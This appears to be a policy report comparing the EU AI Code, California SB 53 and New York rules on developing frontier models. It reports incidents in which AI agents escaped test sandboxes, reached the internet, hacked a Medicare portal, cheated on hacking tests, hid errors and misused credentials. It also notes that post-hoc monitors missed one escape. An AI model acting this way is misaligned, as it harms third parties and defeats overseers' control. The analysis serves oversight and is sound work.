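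UK AISI accepts that it failed to reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Tests that involve two organisations

Anthropic's cases show how a problem can go unnoticed when two organisations share responsibility. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic supplied the models and instructions. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two. Either could have found the problem by testing the connection or reading the logs more carefully, but neither did between the January incident and the July review.

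The EU Code doesn't settle who was responsible for that. Its information security requirement applies to independent outside evaluators, and a company that builds environments for a developer's own tests may not be one. If it isn't, the whole duty stays with the developer. Anthropic is treating the repairs as its responsibility alone, which seems the right reading. "Information security" also usually means protecting secrets, while in this case outsiders needed protection from the model.

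When an outside body runs the whole test, the code's limits on storing and analysing evaluators' test runs make it harder for the developer to monitor them. If the evaluator isn't monitoring a run as it happens, it may go unmonitored. AISI noticed its incident about three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers.

California's law has a similar gap. Lending a model to AISI for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and AISI's testing may not count as the developer's internal use either.

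Anthropic has since tried to close the gap by agreement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its earlier security work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run hacking tests in a sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
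- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision, and report any weakness it finds.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction is still valid, but the statement is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

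These practices are much more specific about containment than either the EU Code or SB 53, but they bind only organisations that want access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic can change the practices.

### What the organisations changed

All three organisations tightened their tests after the incidents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitors reasoning in all training and tests where models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools | Uses a live classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | Is adding live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
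| Internet access | Adds barriers so that one breach doesn't open the way to the internet | Allows none by default in hacking tests | Requires staff to justify each grant of access |
| Impossible tasks | Rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping | Checks that each task has a solution | Checks that models can solve each task by the intended route |

OpenAI's new rules on escalation most directly address what went wrong there. They clarify which teams must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If such rules had applied in May, the team that saw agents reaching the internet would at least have known whom to tell.

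Monitoring has limits too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, the live classifier reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

Better sandboxes also don't remove models' tendency to seek a way out, which both companies trace partly to training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic studied the same question by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated companies to score well. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public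 models misbehaved to the same degree.

Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. But every model that AISI tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear link to how capable the model was. Developers therefore can't safely wait until their models reach a certain level of capability before containing them.

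Anthropic began restricting internal use before the summer, when it introduced a 24-hour alignment review that had to take place before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, during monitored internal use. That is unsurprising, since some runs in Anthropic's July cases lasted longer than the review.

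From April, the company also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the incidents, it began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Deliberate misuse by staff is a separate concern, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among its goals. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by November the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued.

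Anthropic is trying out a two-week wait before a new frontier model helps train its successors. This should make sabotage less likely, because staff would have time to see how the model behaves before it can influence the next one, and two weeks is a big improvement on 24 hours. But the wait begins only after training, so a similar rule at OpenAI would not have covered the weeks in May when agents in training runs first left messages and reached the internet. It also doesn't stop staff from using the model for other work. And the extra time helps only if staff use it to examine the model's behavior. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning signs and the July tests.

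### Whether the rules miss the riskiest period

The incidents strongly support the view that rules written around release miss the most dangerous part of a model's life. Companies add many of their protections when they turn a model into a product, so the same model can be far more dangerous in the laboratory than when a customer uses it. OpenAI found that using the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these hacking tests more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, would have blocked its three main incidents.

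Under the EU Code, a developer's main report to the AI Office is due shortly before it releases a model. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have had to write this report for that model. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

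The more optimistic view is that tests exist to find this kind of behaviour, and that the organisations found it, published it and fixed it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert and published its report a week later. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start its own review two days later, and Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and supports its decision to disclose, although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

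This view is right about what happened after each organisation noticed a problem, but much less convincing about how long they took to notice it. A deadline for reporting incidents is of little use until someone knows that one has occurred. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's models before OpenAI did, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected Anthropic's models.

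Disclosure was also incomplete at first. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were asking for more detail within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that some matters were still undisclosed.

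In their accounts, none of the three organisations credits a code or statute with finding or stopping an incident. In the EU's case, this is partly because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Although the quick corrections are good evidence that companies can learn from a public failure, they do little to show that the rules were working.

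The EU Code covers a model's whole life and California's law covers internal use, so the complaint about release is not quite accurate. But both have too few provisions for protecting outsiders from a model under test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure, which was that "they weren't being monitored". A duty to monitor every test with reduced safeguards, and to name one organisation responsible for containing the model, would have addressed all of these incidents more directly than making existing duties start earlier.

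## Responsibility inside the firm and reports to authorities

The last four commitments of the EU Code cover who in a company manages risk, what the company records and whom it tells. Making one organisation responsible for a test doesn't settle who inside it has to act on a warning, and this was part of the problem at OpenAI in the summer.

### Who answers for a risk

In Commitment 8, Samwald and colleagues divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. In the example project, a test in week 16 showed that the base model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. The four responsibilities might then work like this:

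| Responsibility | Who would usually hold it | Task after week 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Decide how to reduce the risk, and assign engineers to do it |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Check the risk estimate and the safety margin |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tell the board whether the checks can be relied on |
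| Oversight | A board committee or independent council | Make sure the executives follow the company's process |

Other fields use a similar scheme called the three lines of defence. Digital.govt.nz's *ICT Risk Management Guidance*, which the New Zealand government wrote for its own agencies, describes the lines as the managers who run the business, the functions that monitor and advise those managers, and independent audit. The code also assigns responsibility to a fourth group, the board.

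Ownership of a risk goes to the people who run research and products because they create the risk and can do the most about it. A head of research, for example, can quickly move engineers to safety work. But the same person may have promised a launch date, which would give them a strong reason to approve their own work if they also decided whether the safety margin was big enough. The code therefore gives monitoring to a different executive, who "must not also be responsible" for activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. The Australian Department of Finance's *Element 4* similarly recommends that chief risk officers in public bodies advise on risks early but not own them.

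The ban is part of an example arrangement, and the code presumes that a signatory following the whole arrangement has met Measure 8.1. A company whose head of research also monitored risk would lose that presumption, but it could still try to show that it had divided responsibility clearly in some other way. Small and medium-sized companies need only one executive assigned to monitor risk, and the code doesn't repeat the ban for them.

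The European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026 because it was unclear how to interpret these provisions. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, by the surrounding text and related law, and by its purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into a checklist for companies.

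The method used to interpret the ban can change what it prohibits. Suppose a chief risk officer has no research duties, but the head of research sets their bonus. The ordinary meaning of the ban allows this, since the officer doesn't run research. The surrounding text favours a stricter reading, because Measure 8.3 lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The ban's purpose also favours it, since an officer whose pay depends on the head of research has nearly the same conflict of interest as one who runs research. The stricter reading seems better, although the plain wording would support a company that followed the looser one.

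Under Measure 8.2, the board and executives must also see that the people responsible for risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, since their titles achieve little without these resources. Computing power matters most near a release, when a risk team that wants to repeat a test is competing for chips with the engineers finishing the product.

### Protection for whistleblowers

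If these arrangements fail, an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a danger. Under Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, signatories promote "a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues list seven possible signs of such a culture, including telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad performance reviews.

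These are only examples, so a signatory could argue that it has a healthy culture without showing all of them. In Europe, whistleblowers get firmer protection from the EU's whistleblower directive, which the code does not change.

California's protection is narrower but easier to enforce. SB 53, as published by AGORA, bars a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

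A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any accused in a report.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who happened to see weights leaving the network probably wouldn't qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. The EU Code's example covers "any person" who learned the information through work for the company, so it would include the engineer and probably a contractor.

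### What companies write down

The main document under the EU Code is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office by the time it places a model on the market. The most important part of the report is the justification for proceeding. The signatory must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold and how it made the decision to proceed.

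The company in the example might report that 12 in 100 novices succeeded when it repeated its virus study with added safeguards. Adding its margin of ten, it would plan for 22, which is below its limit of 30. It might also say that its argument would fail if somebody found a reliable way around the safeguards. The AI Office could check this reasoning because the report must also contain all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

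The AI Office may receive this evidence after customers have the model. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

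The AI Office learns little from the report about models still in training. However, the company must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office could therefore learn something about the next model from the report on the last one. For details of a particular training run, it would rely mainly on the company's notification and on any questions it asked.

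Several other documents describe risk, and they differ in how much they cover a model that is still in training.

| Document | Who reads it | When | Does it cover a model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | It sets the process, but doesn't report on each model |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Only through plans for future models |
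| EU published summaries | The public | When needed to assess or limit systemic risk | Same as the full documents, with less detail |
| California transparency report | The public | By release | No |
| California and New York summaries of internal-use risk | State offices | Every three months, or on another schedule | Yes, if staff use the model and the company assesses the risk |
| Hiroshima Code report | The public | Voluntary; the first round closed in April 2025 | Only if the organisation chooses to include it |
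| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public | Every three to six months | Yes, it covers unreleased models |

Signatories publish only summaries of the European documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or limit systemic risks. They can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their protections. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

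The summaries of risk from internal use that California and New York require cover more of the development process than other reports to authorities do, but they are confidential. A company in California can submit them on any reasonable schedule instead of every three months if it informs the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the responsible state office to agree to the schedule. Neither law requires a summary if the company hasn't assessed the risk.

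The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members* records a pilot with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, and a launch on 7 February 2025. Participants found some questions repetitive and some terms unclear, and they worried about what would happen to sensitive answers. That worry limits how much a public, voluntary report can reveal about an unfinished model, because a company has little reason to tell competitors about a training run when it can describe its general procedures instead.

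Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a public account of models in development, but Anthropic chooses what to publish and can change the practice. By contrast, a signatory to the EU Code must give the AI Office its Model Report with no redactions except those required by national security law.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

All these documents are due on a schedule, so the company can plan for them. Incidents must be reported faster, and the EU Code and the state laws set very different deadlines for those reports.

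| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including copied weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
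| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The deadlines also start at different moments. Under the EU Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. In California, it starts when the company discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first, so a developer can't gain time by delaying a formal determination.

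In both California and New York, copying a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The EU Code has no such condition. It defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so a theft by hackers counts even if nobody is hurt. For stolen weights, these definitions matter more than the reporting deadline, which Davis Wright Tremaine point out is much shorter in New York than in California.

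New York's law covered more incidents when Governor Hochul first signed it. The National Law Review summarises that version as covering theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so an incident could qualify before anyone was hurt. The amendments kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but removed most thefts from its scope.

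### A theft discovered on a Monday

Take a developer covered by the EU Code and both state laws, with a model already trained on more than 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team finds that somebody has copied the weights to an outside server. These are the latest dates for each report:

| Latest date | Recipient | Condition | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | The theft has already hurt someone, and there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident; neither law lists the contents |
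| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | The theft has already hurt someone | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Saturday 6 March | AI Office | None beyond the copying | Seven items, described below |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The theft has already hurt someone | The same four items as in New York |
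| Saturday 3 April | AI Office | The incident is still unresolved | An update, then another at least every four weeks |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | AI Office | None | Final report, with the root cause and any related patterns |

If nobody has been hurt, only the reports to the AI Office are due. The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can record what it doesn't know yet. The code uses "business days" elsewhere, so the five days here are probably calendar days, and a careful company would file on Friday.

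The 24-hour duty has a gap. Both laws apply it to a "critical safety incident", and a theft isn't one until somebody has been hurt. If a thief threatened to use a stolen model in an attack the next day, the danger would be imminent, but neither law, read literally, would require the company to warn anyone. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but legislators presumably wrote the duty so that warnings wouldn't depend on companies choosing to give them.

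The state duties could begin later. If the company learned on Wednesday 10 March that the thief had used the model to disable a factory's safety controls, and that a worker had died, it would have to report to New York by Saturday 13 March and to California by Thursday 25 March. The EU Code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death would fall on 20 March.

A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems could trigger a report when a human stealing the same file would not. Both states require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

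A developer already has duties early in training, but the states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" above their compute threshold. If a checkpoint were stolen 40% of the way through the run, the company could argue that the stolen weights weren't yet those of a frontier model. The EU promise avoids this problem because it covers incidents along the whole lifecycle.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

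A 2026 breach tests these rules in a case where no weights left the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

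According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September and said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

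OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

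Of these rules, only the EU Code might have required a report. Its five-day deadline covers serious breaches "including" cyberattacks. If OpenAI knew of its model's role by 12 August, a report was due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the breach but before the deadline.

OpenAI could argue that the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company, and that the breach wasn't "serious", a word the code doesn't define for cybersecurity. The agent took no personal data and did no lasting damage that OpenAI could find. But it ran its own instructions on a government health agency's server and retrieved non-public files. Reporting would have been safer, especially since the code doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

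Even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under EU law. The code does not require anyone to tell the victim, so Australia would have learned of the breach only if OpenAI or a European official chose to tell it.

California's law almost certainly didn't require an incident report. Nobody was hurt, the harm was far short of a catastrophe, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI might have had to mention the breach in a confidential summary of internal-use risk, but only if it had assessed the breach as part of a catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower chapter would have given little help to an employee who wanted to warn the Australian government in August, because it doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

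New York's amended law wasn't in force, and its definition would have excluded the breach for the same reasons. The version Hochul first signed came closer to covering it. That version's reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at user request", again if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. A model that hacks a government server when asked to research spending fits the description of the behavior well, but whether it shows an increased risk of critical harm is more debatable.

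A reporting threshold based on injury excludes most of the events from which a regulator could learn before anyone is hurt. The EU Code handles this better because it also requires signatories to track and report patterns in near misses that may be connected to a serious incident. There are still reasonable arguments for a high threshold, since a state office that received every odd result from billions of runs could easily miss the important ones, and California's legislators wanted a light law.

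None of the deadlines would have sped up the discovery, and a company that is slow to review its training runs gets more time than one that monitors them live. Samwald and colleagues partly anticipate this in a recital, where they warn that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it. They would require companies to keep records in advance. The methods they suggest for finding incidents, such as following media reports and taking reports from users, suit a released model better than an agent in a test.

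OpenAI has since begun to report more on its own initiative. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that on 16 September the company disclosed six other incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that in these incidents, unreleased models in training and evaluation hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. The state laws mostly leave out such incidents. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when. It disclosed four more in October, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that two which the company rated "critical" had taken months to come to light.

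## Legal force and enforcement

A developer that hides an incident or trains past its own risk limit could face bad publicity, a $1 million penalty or a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The consequence depends on which rule it broke and whether any official has the power and staff to enforce it.

### Promises without a sanction

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments set no penalties and name no body to decide whether a company has complied. If the developer in the example skipped every test during training, governments could criticise it but could not fine it or take any other action under these two texts.

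Public criticism works better as enforcement when outsiders can see whether a company kept its promise. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline. Organisations that report under the Hiroshima Code answer a common set of questions, so readers can compare their answers and notice what one leaves out. But outsiders can't see a training run, so a company that broke its promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks would probably face no criticism until an employee or an embedded evaluator spoke up.

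Voluntary promises can also matter later if legislators write them into law, as they did with safety frameworks, or if another rule refers to normal practice, as the EU Code does in its definition of best practice. A company that had publicly promised to assess risks before training would find it harder to tell the AI Office that the industry considers such assessments unnecessary.

### What signing the EU Code changes

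Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but they must meet the duties in Article 55. They can rely on the Code to show compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

The code's list of objectives, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law, for example because its security failed against an attack that the code's controls didn't cover. Conversely, a signatory that kept no register of the devices holding its weights would have broken a commitment in the code, but it could still try to show that it had protected the weights adequately in some other way.

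Kroet (2025) reported that the first 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories to the whole code. Some, such as IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, are less likely than Google or OpenAI to have a model with systemic risk. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

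The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not sign the code, such as Meta, must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

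The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act only partly supports this, because it requires the Commission to take account of a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine but doesn't say they must lower it. A company that committed to monitoring its models and didn't do so might look worse than one that had made no commitments.

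According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since companies that refuse face more work and scrutiny. But Meta's refusal shows that a large company can accept that burden. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, though they would then have to prove their compliance in the same way as Meta.

### The Commission's powers

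For a year after the duties in Article 55 took effect, the European Commission couldn't punish a company that ignored them. The Commission's *General FAQ* on providers' obligations describes that year as a period of collaboration, in which the AI Office would assume good faith if a signatory didn't carry out every commitment immediately. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

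| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies, or after a justified request from its scientific panel |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Request safety mitigations (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
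| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | When this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | When the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

The power to demand information is probably the most useful enforcement power while a model is in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, officials can ask for the documents that providers must keep under Article 55 and for anything else they need to assess compliance. In the example project, they could ask in week 5 for the results of the week 4 tests.

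If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

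Ordering a company to correct a safety failure is harder. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The text doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties. The Commission can request safety mitigations only after it has evaluated the model and found serious cause for concern. Read literally, the article lets the Commission order a company to correct its documentation immediately, but not to fix a safety failure such as a leaking sandbox until that evaluation is done.

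The Commission's power to withdraw a model has fewer written conditions than its power to request mitigations. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so it would have trouble justifying any of these steps if a smaller one would work.

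None of these powers expressly lets the Commission halt a training run. Withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, and the developer in week 16 has not yet released its model. The Commission could argue that a pause in training is a mitigation measure, but it would need to evaluate the unfinished model before requesting one, and the developer would reply that Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act.

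The European Commission can fine a company for past conduct, whatever stage the model has since reached. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, as much as a leading model can cost to build. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

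The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so hiding a weak safety record could make the company's position worse.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also set up tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, which could help it learn about training runs that outsiders cannot see.

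The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered cybersecurity and physical protection, including how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

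Three of the four safety topics apply before release, so the questions covered much of the development process. A company that ignores a request receives another, then risks a fine for not replying.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was seeking more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

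*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission has said only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

These would be difficult first cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which were commercial products, than for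 the research models that the companies never meant to release, because the Act applies to a model's provider once the model is on the market.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, at a time when the Commission could not yet impose fines and had promised signatories some patience. The companies could argue that the Commission is trying to punish them for that period. To avoid this argument, the Commission would probably need to show that a failure continued into August, for example that a company kept running similar tests without adequate monitoring.

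The Commission can also take longer to open a formal investigation than a developer takes to pretrain a model. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and the Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, almost 20 weeks later. The developer in the example needs only 16 weeks for pretraining. If the Commission took as long to respond to a problem in week 4, the model would be in its final tests before a formal investigation began.

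Limited staffing is one reason to doubt that action will be faster. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan. METR and Apollo Research each assigned six people to a single company, so the unit could match either group's effort at six companies only if it did nothing else. The right to appoint independent experts will help, but officials still have to choose them and judge their findings.

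In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute, test results and similar matters. They also want the Commission to be ready to use all of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Verification seems the more urgent of the two, since even a large fine does little to deter a company that expects not to be caught.

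### State penalties and audits

The maximum penalties in American states are much smaller. In California, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. It can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or by making a prohibited false or misleading statement.

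Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but can't impose the penalty. The section penalises only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the section provides no penalty if they don't.

California's legislators originally considered a higher maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They also agreed to excuse a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is about 26 minutes of income. The penalty alone would hardly deter such a company, but a lawsuit could also expose internal documents and damage its reputation.

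New York similarly reduced its penalties. Its attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This power could matter more than the penalties, since the office could, for example, try to clarify how much a company must write to describe its safety measures "in detail".

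| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum penalty | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
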